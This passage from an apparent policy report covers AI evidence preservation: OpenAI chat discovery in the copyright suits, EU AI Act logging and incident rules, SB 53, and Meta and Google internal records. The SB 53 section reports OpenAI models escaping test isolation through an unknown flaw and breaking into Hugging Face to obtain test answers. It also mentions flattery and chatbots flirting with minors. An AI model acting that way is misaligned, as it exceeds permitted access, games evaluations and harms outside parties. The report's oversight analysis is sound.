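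OpenAI had also replaced some of the selected chats. The publishers attribute over a million replacements to continued deletion and another 731,402 to what OpenAI called a processing error. They put the total at 10% of the sample, though these figures come to about 9%. The publishers say the replacements reduced the share of chats in which ChatGPT had retrieved articles from the web, which would bias the sample on one of the main points in dispute. Replacements chosen at random from similar chats might do little damage.

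In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million chats, which *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes as recently discovered. The chats date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to block copied text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). An investigator of harmful outputs should likewise ask for chats from before a safety filter was in place, because they show what the model produced without it.

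### The duty to preserve and Rule 37(e)

Companies in US federal litigation must preserve relevant evidence even without a court order. The federal appeals court in New York held in *Fujitsu v. Federal Express* (2001) that this duty begins when a company has notice that the evidence is relevant to a lawsuit, or should know that it may be relevant to a future one. The company must then suspend routine deletion of relevant material, which is called a litigation hold. It must take reasonable, proportionate steps to preserve material within its control, so it does not normally have to keep everything.

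A letter from a bereaved family's lawyer would clearly trigger the duty. A news report that a user died after months of conversations with a chatbot probably would too, but an automated flag that nobody read probably would not. OpenAI breaches no duty if it purges a deleted chat on its normal schedule before it has any warning of a claim.

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets out what a court can do when electronic evidence is lost. It applies only if:

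1. the company should have preserved the information for litigation;
2. the information is lost because the company failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it; and
3. nothing else can restore or replace it.

If the loss harms the other side's case, the court may order measures no greater than necessary to cure that harm, such as barring the company from using the surviving part of the evidence. The harshest penalties require a finding that the company intended to deprive the other side of the information, and even gross carelessness is not enough. With that finding, the court may presume that the lost material was unfavourable to the company, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or decide the case against the company. Courts have also applied the rule to employees' messages that Google allowed its software to delete.

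A specific preservation order helps because a company that disobeys it can be penalised under a different part of the rule, 37(b). The court can then treat disputed facts as proved or exclude evidence without finding that the company intended to deprive the other side of information. It will still consider whether the company disobeyed wilfully.

The publishers relied on both parts when they asked for sanctions in July 2026. They allege that OpenAI kept deleting chats after Wang's order, destroyed virtually all the logs from its programming interface, and misled the court about its ability to search chats. An OpenAI engineer had sworn in May 2025 that its systems had no mechanism for searching a large set of chats for specific content. According to the publishers, his testimony in April 2026 showed that the company already had search tools and had assembled 78 million de-identified chats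 by June 2023. The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats, find that the logs show substantial copying, and instruct the jury accordingly.

OpenAI answered on 14 August that the publishers had based their request on routine practices and a mischaracterisation of events, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). OpenAI had told the publishers in May that the 78 million chats had been available for inspection since April 2025. The date of each deletion matters because the order stopped covering new deletions on 26 September 2025, although the general duty to preserve continued and the October agreement expressly left Rule 37(e) in force.

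Whoever is right, an investigator should ask what datasets and test results a company already has before accepting that a search is impossible. OpenAI stores older chats in a compressed form that can be searched only by limited details, such as the date. A company can therefore truthfully say that searching its billions of chats would be slow and expensive, even when another of its teams has a smaller, searchable collection.

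The court had not ruled on the main copyright question as of 2 November (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The US government supports OpenAI (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case*). A ruling that training on the articles was lawful would not necessarily settle the claims about copied outputs, where the missing chats matter most.

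### Deletion rights and chats that nobody stores

Wang's order overrode foreign privacy laws without analysing them. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask a company to erase their data, and the company should not keep it longer than necessary. An exception for legal duties covers only duties under EU law or the law of an EU country, so it does not cover a New York order. Another exception covers data that a company needs for legal claims. OpenAI would struggle to justify keeping every European's chats on that basis, because the publishers' own estimates implied that at least 99.994% of chats were irrelevant.

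Lightcap asked whether the order violated the GDPR but answered only that OpenAI had to follow the law. The October agreement largely avoided the issue by releasing the European data from preservation. This helped protect European users' privacy, but a European regulator relying on the American order would have lost its protection for the most relevant chats. The regulator would have needed its own order, like the one the Commission sent to X.

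Zero-retention contracts are a bigger obstacle, since a court order can't recover logs that were never kept. The business that built the chatbot may have its own copy of the chats, so an investigator should send that business a preservation demand too. Otherwise, only a law that requires logging in advance, such as the EU AI Act where it applies, would help.

Encryption could have a similar effect. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) announced plans to encrypt messages on users' devices so that OpenAI could not read them. Automated systems would still look for safety problems and could send the most serious to human reviewers. A preserved chat might then be unreadable without the user's key, leaving the moderation log as the company's main record of what happened.

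Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, made the opposite criticism in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*. He argued that if OpenAI really cared about privacy, it would not collect all this data. This is a fair point about privacy, but a company that keeps no data also protects itself from investigation.

### Keeping less than everything

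| What the company keeps | What it can still prove | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Every chat, in segregated storage | Almost anything in the text | Little evidence, but users lose the right to delete and a breach could expose them |
| A random sample | How common a type of output is | Almost any particular chat |
| Flagged chats only | What the classifier caught and how staff responded | Whatever the classifier missed |
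| Redacted chats | The general content of the answers | Names, ages, places and links that may be evidence |
| Hashed prompts with metadata | Whether a known prompt was sent, when, and to which model | Any prompt the investigator does not already have |

Sampling is a poor way to investigate what happened to one person. If a company keeps 20 million chats out of 20 billion, the chance that it keeps a particular one is one in 1,000. A sample can also miss very rare outputs altogether. If one chat in ten million contains instructions for a weapon, a sample of 20 million would contain two on average, but would have about a 14% chance of containing none.

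A company that keeps only flagged chats deletes the ones its classifier missed, which makes the classifier look better than it is. According to his parents, the last photograph Adam Raine sent ChatGPT scored 0% for self-harm, so a company that relied on that score would have deleted it. Keeping a small random sample of unflagged chats would largely fix the problem, because the company could estimate how many harmful chats the classifier missed. Suppose a company keeps a random million of its billion unflagged chats. If reviewers find 30 prohibited answers among them, the classifier missed roughly 30,000 in total.

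Redaction can remove the most important fact in a case. If a user tells a chatbot that he is 15 and names his school, a de-identification tool may delete both details, even though they are evidence that the company had reason to know he was a child. It makes more sense to keep the original under seal and give investigators a redacted copy, with a label such as "age" or "web address" in place of each deletion. The investigators can then ask a judge to unseal specific passages.

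Hashes are useful when someone else has the text. If parents find a conversation on their child's phone, the company can hash the same prompts and check them against its records, which would confirm that the child sent those words and show which model answered. Any small change to the text breaks the match, so the company could also hash every run of eight words to allow partial matches. Investigators would still need to know what text to look for, so they could not discover a new kind of harmful request from a list of hashes. Hashing also protects privacy less than it seems to, because anyone with the list can hash millions of likely prompts and look for matches. A secret key held by an independent custodian would make this much harder.

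Segregated storage preserves the most evidence, but the company under investigation still controls the files. The court could require hashes of the files at the outset, and of any sample as soon as the parties agree on it. The hashes would make later replacements easy to detect, but would not recover the missing chats.

A regulator investigating a harmful output could usually ask for much less than Wang did. It could require the developer to preserve the accounts involved in full, all flagged chats in the relevant category from the period of the incident, and a random sample of everything else, including chats that users delete. The order should expire after, say, 90 days unless the regulator justifies renewing it.

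## Duties under the EU AI Act to log, keep and hand over records

A preservation order cannot protect logs that a company never kept or has already deleted. The EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, requires some companies to create logs before anything goes wrong, but its logging articles cover only systems that it classes as high-risk, and the EU has postponed them until at least December 2027. Even then, they probably won't cover a general chatbot. Regulators can still learn a lot about a chatbot under other parts of the Act, but there may be no record of the conversation they are investigating.

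### Which duties apply in December 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and moved several start dates. EU lawmakers said they did this because technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready, which made compliance more expensive than expected.

| Duty or power | Articles | Start date | In force on 5 December 2026? |
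|---|---|---|---|
| Logs and technical documentation for high-risk systems | 11, 12, 18, 19, 26 | 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses listed in Annex III; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | No |
| Serious-incident reports for high-risk systems | 73 | 2 August 2026 on paper | Not in practice |
| Documentation of general-purpose models, and extra duties for the most powerful | 53, 55 | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models on the market before then | Yes, for newer models |
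| Commission's powers to demand documents from model providers and evaluate models | 91, 92 | 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| AI Office's powers over many chatbots | 75, 75a | 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 50(2) | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for older systems | Yes |
| Ban on certain systems that make intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | 5 | 2 December 2026 | Yes |

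Companies seem to have nothing to report under Article 73 yet, although the Omnibus did not postpone the article itself. The article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027.

A high-risk system that is already on the market when the rules start will be exempt until its design changes significantly, unless public authorities are meant to use it. A company could therefore launch a recruitment tool in November 2027 and never have to log anything under the Act if it didn't change the design. Few AI products stay unchanged for long, but the company and the regulator may disagree about whether an update was significant. A change log would be the best evidence, but an exempt company may not have kept one.

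Providers of general-purpose models launched before 2 August 2025 also have more time. The Act does not require them to document these models, which include OpenAI's GPT-4o and xAI's Grok 4, until August 2027.

### What a high-risk system must record

The Act places most duties on providers, the companies that develop a system and market it under their own name. Deployers, the organisations that use the system in their work, have fewer duties. High-risk uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review.

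*Article 12*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial changes, and that help the provider and deployer monitor the system.

The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a public place. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs produced a match and who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the Act does not specify whether a log must include the full input and output, the model version or the classifier scores. Ezell and colleagues propose that companies store all of these.

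Flux Point Studios, a technology vendor, advises companies to log what the Act's purposes require and "no more", and to use pseudonyms where possible. This is sensible privacy advice, but an investigator may later need a detail that seemed unnecessary at the time. Technical standards could eventually settle what a good log contains. Until they are ready, companies can consult a non-binding record-keeping guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor.

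Article 18 requires providers to keep the technical documentation, which describes the system's design, data, testing and changes, for ten years after launch. Logs must be kept for only six months at minimum, by providers according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19* and by deployers according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The system's purpose may justify keeping them longer, while data protection law may require earlier deletion. In 2032 an investigator could therefore learn how a company tested a recruitment tool in 2028, but probably not why the tool rejected a particular applicant that same year. A request to the United States for legal assistance may also take longer than six months.

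A regulator can obtain the logs by making a reasoned request under Article 21, if the provider controls them. Article 74 also gives it access to training and test data. It can demand source code if it needs the code to check compliance and other methods have failed. Equality bodies and other agencies that protect fundamental rights can ask the regulator for its documents. The rejected applicant can complain to the regulator and may be entitled to an explanation from the employer, but the Act gives her no right to read the logs.

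### Incident reports and the rule against altering evidence

Once the high-risk rules start, providers will have to report serious incidents. According to Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, these include serious harm to people's health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

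The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives a general deadline for reporting an incident of 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. These are outer limits, because the provider has to report immediately once it finds a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It can send an incomplete report and complete it later. The Act required the Commission to publish guidance by 2 August 2025, but the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) appeared on 26 September, and only as a draft for consultation.

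After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, but it must inform the authorities before it carries out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause.

This rule gives the evidence limited protection. The provider has to notify the regulator but doesn't need its permission, so it could start changing the system immediately afterward. The Act doesn't explicitly require it to save a copy first. The rule applies to investigations that alter the system, so a company might also argue that it doesn't cover rolling back an update, because that is a repair.

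Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 show why it matters to keep a copy of a system before repairing it, although Article 73 would probably not have applied to Grok. A regulator would have wanted xAI to take the bot offline just as quickly, but would also have wanted the code, prompt and settings that xAI replaced. If Article 73 had applied, the regulator would have had to request them after xAI notified it and before xAI made the repair.

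### Records about general-purpose models

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, can perform a wide range of tasks. Article 53 requires their providers to write technical documentation, keep it up to date and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The documentation must describe the model's architecture, its training methods, where the training data came from and how the provider selected it. It must also explain the key design choices and what the model "is designed to optimise for".

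This last requirement could have helped investigate the flattering GPT-4o update, if the Act had applied at the time. The model was clearly designed to optimise for the user ratings in its training reward. The documentation might not have included their exact weight, but the AI Office would have known from it what to ask about.

Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must test such a model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft, and document and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

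The Act leaves most of the detail to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign it agree to:

- keep earlier versions of the model documentation until ten years after the model's release, and protect them from unintended changes
- send a first report of a serious incident within two days for critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm
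- describe the chain of events and the root cause, including the inputs, the outputs and any safeguard that failed
- keep their records of the incident for at least five years
- keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments

Ezell and colleagues criticized the third draft of the Code for requiring a root cause analysis without explaining how to do one or what information to base it on. The final version names the inputs and outputs as part of the analysis. But it doesn't require companies to log every conversation, so a company may have to explain an output whose prompt it has already deleted.

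The Code is voluntary. In 2025 xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the incident rules, and Meta refused to sign. Both must still meet the Act's requirements, but they can show that they do in other ways.

The Commission can demand a company's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page. If that is not enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Access can be through a programming interface or other technical means, "including source code", according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. Experts could use this access to repeat a harmful request thousands of times. But neither article requires the company to keep the model version that caused the harm. Without model version attestation, the experts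 would have to trust the company that they were testing the right version.

The Act also makes it easier to get documents from abroad. A provider outside the EU must normally appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps a copy of the model's technical documentation for ten years after the model is released. The AI Office can ask for that copy without involving an American court. The copy would describe the model but wouldn't include what it produced for a particular user.

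### A chatbot that makes an illegal image

Suppose that in September 2026 an American company launches a general chatbot that can also edit photographs. On 10 January 2027, a user gets it to turn a photograph of a colleague into a realistic nude, saves the picture and deletes the chat. The company purges deleted chats after 30 days, so this one disappears on 9 February. The colleague discovers the picture on 20 February and complains.

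The chatbot is almost certainly not high-risk, because it is not a safety component of a regulated product and the uses listed in Annex III do not include general conversation or image editing. An employer who used it to rank job applicants could turn it into a high-risk system and take on a provider's duties, but that would not create a log of a picture someone made at home.

| | If the chatbot were high-risk and the postponed rules applied | As a general chatbot |
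|---|---|---|
| Must the system log events? | Yes, though not necessarily the full prompt and picture | No |
| How long must the company keep the logs? | At least six months, so until 10 July | No minimum, unless the AI Office orders one |
| Must it report the incident? | Yes, if the incident is serious | Only if a model with systemic risk was involved and the incident is serious |
| Must it give notice before altering the system to investigate? | Yes, if the change could affect findings about the cause | No |
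| Who can see the logs? | The AI Office, on request | The AI Office, if any logs exist |

Whether the company must report the picture may depend on which model made it. Many chatbots pass image requests to a separate model, which may be small enough to fall below the threshold for systemic risk even if the chatbot's language model is above it. The company would then have no duty to report the picture.

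In July 2026, the European Union gave the AI Office the power to supervise systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI within very large online platforms. This should cover Grok both on X and in its standalone app, whereas Ofcom could investigate the creation of illegal images only on X. The AI Office can demand documents, inspect premises in the EU, and order a company to explain its system. If a company ignores a binding order, the office can fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

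The office can also order a company to retain any data and documents the office considers necessary. In the example, an order on 20 February would come 11 days too late to preserve the chat. It could still protect the classifier configuration, the safety tests and any separate moderation log.

The power's wording does not limit it to companies suspected of breaking the law. The AI Office could therefore try ordering chatbot companies, before anyone complains, to keep moderation logs and a random sample of images for six months. This would close part of the gap without a new law, although a random sample would rarely include the image under investigation. A company might argue that the order was disproportionate or conflicted with users' privacy, and the power is too new for the courts to have settled the matter.

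Article 5's new ban on certain sexual images may give companies a stronger reason to keep records than the logging rules do. A provider breaks the ban by offering a system intended to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider also breaks it if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Article 5 doesn't require records, but a company that wants to defend its safeguards will need dated test results, the history of its filter settings and evidence of how it responded to reports of misuse.

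The term "reproducible" could become difficult to apply because the Act does not specify how often an output must recur. If the chatbot produces a prohibited picture in three of 10,000 attempts, a patient user can reproduce it, but most testers would conclude that the filter works. The AI Office would also have to distinguish plain requests from clever attempts to evade the filter, so logs of how users obtained the pictures would be useful to both sides.

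The ban also does not cover all the images in the Grok scandal that prompted it. It covers realistic depictions of intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, but not partial nudity that leaves those parts covered, so Grok's bikini images would probably still be legal under this part of the Act. Investigators would need to sort the images by how much they show before counting violations.

Testing for the worst material may become legally easier, at least in some countries. According to the preamble of the EU's Omnibus, the ban does not prevent legitimate compliance testing where national law provides a defence. Testers in countries without such a defence could face the same problem as in the UK.

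The Act requires providers to mark AI-generated pictures in a form that software can detect, but the mark only has to show that AI made or altered the picture. The colleague might therefore be able to prove that her picture is fake without learning which company's system made it.

The Commission may not be free to use relevant records it already has. The AI Office may use information it collects about these systems only to enforce the AI Act. According to the preamble, officials can use information from a Digital Services Act case in an AI Act case, or the reverse, only if the company agrees. If the Commission already had Grok's filter settings from its case against X, the AI Office might therefore have to request them again. The second request protects companies from having an answer used for a purpose they did not expect, but it takes time, and a log could expire between the two requests.

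### California's SB 53 and the Hugging Face breach

California would probably not require a report of the colleague's picture either. Its SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of the most powerful models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it, or inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers that redact their published safety documents must keep the unredacted versions for five years, but the law doesn't require them to keep logs of users' conversations.

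In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an article for the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue that SB 53 might not have covered a break-in by an AI system at Hugging Face. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attack came from its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, during a test of their hacking abilities.

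OpenAI had turned off the safety classifiers for the test and isolated the models from the internet. The models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the test answers.

Three of the four kinds of incident in SB 53 require at least an injury to someone, and the breach injured nobody. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and must demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the breach clearly meets all these conditions. The models may have used every available means to finish the task without trying to hide what they were doing. OpenAI was testing for hacking, not deception, so the incident arguably fell outside a test designed to provoke deception. The increased risk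 would be the hardest condition to prove, because the breach hurt nobody and did limited financial damage.

This last point is debatable, because a model that finds an unknown flaw, escapes isolation and attacks a real company seems like fairly good evidence of increased risk. But the developer first decides whether the law applies, using logs that outsiders cannot see. If it decides that the models did not deceive anyone, the state may never learn enough to disagree. Arnold and Llerena object that a reporting law should produce this information, not require a developer to have it before reporting. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way, so their laws have the same weakness.

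Even a mandatory report would have contained little more than a date and a short description. An investigator would want to know what instructions the models received, how OpenAI had isolated them, when it detected the attack and whether anything similar had happened before. OpenAI disclosed the breach voluntarily and could choose which of these details to include.

The EU rules might not have required a report either. Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents, and OpenAI could have argued that the damage was not serious enough or that one of the models was not yet on the market. But OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. That gives the AI Office a better argument for demanding a report than anything in SB 53.

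### Cost, trade secrets and security

Companies object that record-keeping is expensive, and the EU accepted a version of this argument when it postponed the high-risk rules. Storage cost alone is a weak reason for a large company not to keep logs. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume of about 2.5 billion messages a day, six months of messages and answers would fill about 1,800 terabytes, assuming four kilobytes per pair. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte a month, storage would cost about $37,000 a month. Saving the full context window each time might take 100 kilobytes and raise the cost to about $900,000 a month. Images and backups would add more.

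The greater costs are probably staff, security and finding records when an authority asks. These costs are harder for a small company to bear, which is why the Omnibus lets smaller firms use simplified technical documentation. Arnold and Llerena suggest making incident reports less burdensome by accepting a short notice first and a full report after the company has dealt with the emergency. They would also allow periodic reports for less urgent matters.

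A rule that requires a company to report only what it finds in its own risk assessments is cheaper to follow, but it gives the company a reason to assess less. Arnold and Llerena therefore recommend minimum standards for those assessments. Similarly, a chatbot company that deletes everything may be harder to prosecute than a competitor that voluntarily keeps detailed logs. A minimum logging requirement for both would remove that advantage.

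Companies also worry about trade secrets, which the Act requires authorities to protect. Authorities may request the source code of a high-risk system only as a last resort. If the AI Office opens a case, it can negotiate how much of its file the accused company may see, so that one company does not learn another's secrets. The Office may still disclose and use whatever it needs to prove a violation.

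The security objection seems stronger. A store of private conversations is attractive to thieves, and logs of successful attempts to evade a filter could teach others how to do it. Giving a regulator a copy of a model's weights would create another place to steal them from. For many tests, the Commission can avoid this by using the model through an API while the weights stay with the company. It could similarly examine sensitive logs on a computer the company controls, but it would then need hashes or an independent custodian to be sure the company had not changed the logs.

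The Act also requires authorities to request only data that is strictly necessary, to protect it, and to delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. These rules reduce the damage from a breach, but deletion could also destroy the last copy of a log that a victim needs for a later lawsuit, if the company deleted its own copy after six months. Before deleting anything, authorities could ask whether a related case is pending and give the victim time to seek a preservation order.

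## Meta's chatbot rules and Google's deleted messages: proof of internal decisions

Companies know that a regulator may read the documentation that the EU AI Act requires, so the rules, emails and chat messages that employees write for each other are often better evidence of what the company decided. Leaked rules showed that Meta had permitted its chatbots to flirt with children, and a lawsuit later revealed some of the arguments among its staff. Google let employees' chats be deleted automatically while Epic Games was suing it, and a jury had to decide what to infer from the missing messages.

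### What Meta's rules allowed

In August 2025 Reuters reported on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of about 200 pages. It set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. The rules permitted a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to compliment a child's attractiveness, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carries the Reuters text. One of the acceptable examples involved an eight-year-old. However, the rules forbade describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

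According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it. Their approval is good evidence that the document was official policy rather than a draft. It doesn't show that each of them had read the passages about children, but comments on the drafts might.

Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. It removed the passages on romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He said those policies prohibited sexualising children and admitted that Meta had enforced them inconsistently. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters flagged, and it declined to provide the new version of the document.

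If Stone is right, Meta's staff had two contradictory sets of instructions, and an investigator would need to find out which one they followed. The investigator could also use the drafting history to test his claim of an error. If a reviewer questioned the example involving an eight-year-old and a colleague replied that it should stay, Meta would find it hard to call the passage a mistake.

### What legislators and attorneys general demanded

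On 15 August Josh Hawley (2025), who chairs a US Senate subcommittee on crime, announced an investigation and gave Meta five weeks to produce its records. He asked for every draft and version of the standards, a list of the products they governed, classifier specifications, guidelines for evaluators, risk reviews and incident logs. He also wanted documents showing who decided to revise the standards, when and why, and what then changed in the products. He told Meta to preserve emails, chat messages, task trackers and any personal devices that staff used for work.

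This request is better than those in most of the letters about Grok, because it covers both the decision and its implementation. But it doesn't mention system prompts, training data or the labels that contractors gave to example conversations, and an investigator would need all of these to trace how the rule reached a chatbot. The request was not a subpoena, but deliberately destroying records to obstruct a congressional investigation is still a federal crime.

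Senator Ed Markey urged Meta to keep minors off its chatbots altogether. He pointed out that Meta supposedly bars children from its platforms, yet its standards repeatedly used them in hypothetical examples. Those examples are evidence of what Meta foresaw, because a company that wrote a rule about an eight-year-old can't easily claim later that it never expected a child that young to use its chatbots.

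Forty-four attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies later that month, warning that they would hold the companies responsible for knowingly harming children. Texas served Meta with a legally binding civil investigative demand, but its inquiry concerned chatbots marketed as mental health tools.

### From a written rule to a chatbot's answer

Suppose a log shows a Meta chatbot flirting with a 13-year-old. If the log were the only evidence, Meta could plausibly say the model had malfunctioned. That defence would be much weaker if the company had told its staff to accept such replies. OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update despite testers' doubts, but nobody has produced an OpenAI rule that called flattery acceptable.

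Willison considers documents like Meta's some of the best available on how these systems can be expected to behave. But a reply that complies with a rule may have been caused by something other than the rule. A model trained on romantic fiction might flirt with anyone unless somebody stops it, and Meta's standards described which replies were acceptable, not which were ideal.

If the rule affected the model, it most likely did so through the people who train it. Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz told Tech Policy Press that both Meta's own staff and contractors who train its models consulted the document. A contractor whose rules permit romantic replies to children won't mark one as a violation, so the model gets no signal to avoid them. An investigator would need most of the records below to prove that this happened.

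| Where the rule could take effect | Record to obtain | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors' labels | Dated guidelines sent to contractors; their labels on conversations with minors | They began accepting romantic replies after receiving the rule |
| Training | List of labelled examples used in each training run | Those labels went into the version that produced the output |
| System prompt | Dated prompts for teenagers' accounts and for each chatbot character | The prompt permits romance, or limits only explicit sex |
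| Safety classifier | Classifier configuration for users under 18 | Romance with minors has no category, or its action is "allow" |
| Testing | Test questions and marking criteria | Testers passed romantic replies to minors |

For example, if contractors accepted 5% of romantic replies to minors before the rule and 85% afterwards, they were probably applying it. The investigator could then compare models trained before and after the rule. If both produced romantic replies to minors equally often, the rule did not cause the behaviour, though it might explain why nobody had fixed it.

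The same records, along with Meta's deployment logs, would show whether its correction in August 2025 changed the chatbots or only the document.

### What New Mexico learned about executives' decisions

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023 over the dangers Facebook and Instagram posed to children. Meta released its AI companions in early 2024, so the state had to argue for including chatbots in the case. Meta objected in October 2025 that chatbots were irrelevant and that producing the records was "entirely infeasible" with two months left to gather facts. The state won at a hearing on 7 November, according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025).

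Eleven weeks later, internal emails and messages about the chatbots became public in a court filing. *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (Reuters, 2026) reported on them, and LexisNexis reposts it in full. If Meta produced the emails and messages because of the November ruling, at least part of the task was feasible after all.

The messages show that safety staff objected early. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not consider it "advisable or defensible" to offer adults romantic chatbots that portrayed minors. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block these chatbots. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried that sexual conversations might become teenagers' main use of the companions and asked whether Meta wanted its products to be known for that.

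The evidence about Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, is less direct:

| Date | Record | What it attributes to Zuckerberg |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Message from an employee whose name is redacted | Block explicit conversations with at least younger teenagers; stop adults using underage characters for romance |
| 20 February 2024 | Summary of a meeting | Be "less restrictive than proposed"; let adults have racier conversations about sex |
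| March 2024 | Messages between two employees | Reject parental controls for the chatbots |

The state argued that Zuckerberg had overruled his safety staff. Stone accused it of "cherry-picking documents" and said that even these showed that Zuckerberg wanted to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users. Both readings have some support, because a ban on explicit chatbots would still allow romantic ones. In the March exchange, the employees also discussed romantic chatbots that would be open to users under 18.

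Zuckerberg wrote none of the cited documents. In the parental controls exchange, one employee reported that managers had attributed the decision to "Mark", so his words had passed through at least two people. The managers might have misunderstood him, or used his name to end an argument. Better evidence would include his own messages, notes by others at the 20 February meeting and the proposal he found too restrictive. Without seeing that proposal, investigators cannot tell whether "less restrictive" meant removing a warning, removing a ban or something in between.

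Test results can show what a company knew without guesswork about who said what. Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) reported such results during the trial that February. Because Meta had not released the product, the results can't establish what its users experienced. An investigator would want the equivalent results for the chatbots Meta did release, and the date each executive received them.

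### How the New Mexico case ended

In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had committed 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. The jurors had to count the minors who would not have used Meta's platforms if the company had properly informed them of the risks. The verdict therefore provides little evidence about the chatbots.

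Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a second trial without a jury. On 6 August he ruled that Meta had helped create a public nuisance and ordered it to pay $567 million into a fund, mostly to treat children's mental health (First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026)). He also ordered Meta to prevent New Mexico users under 18 from having romantic or sexualised conversations with its chatbots, and adults from simulating such conversations with minors.

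In his chatbot order, Biedscheid cited an expert who described how people could misuse the chatbots, and found that Meta should have expected them to. He did not base the order on the leaked standards or on any decision by Zuckerberg. He noted that Meta had spent much of the case describing how teenagers evade its safety tools, yet expressed "exasperated surprise" that they misused its chatbots. New Mexico got the restriction it wanted, but the judgment does not settle who at Meta approved chatbot romance with minors.

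Checking that Meta obeys the order may be difficult. The state had asked for a monitor who could investigate Meta's internal systems and take confidential reports from employees, according to Fortune (2026). Biedscheid refused because the proposed standards were too vague. Instead, Meta must report on its own compliance twice a year for five years. That period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that the company plans to appeal and has no deadline for introducing the measures.

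The rest of the judgment relied more on internal messages. In an October 2020 chat, a Meta employee wrote that the feature suggesting people a user may know was responsible for 80% of "violating adult/minor connections". Biedscheid cited this among his findings on how Meta connected predators with children. The figure is one employee's, and it would be worth requesting the calculation behind it. At Google, a chat like this could have been deleted the next day.

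### Google's 24-hour chats

In 2008 Google made "off the record" the default for its employees' instant messages, in a memo that mentioned the legal and regulatory matters the company was facing. By 2020 its chat software deleted one-to-one messages after 24 hours unless someone turned history on. Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, sued Google that August over its app store. Google told the employees concerned to preserve relevant messages but did not change the default deletion setting, so they had to recognise relevant chats and save them within a day.

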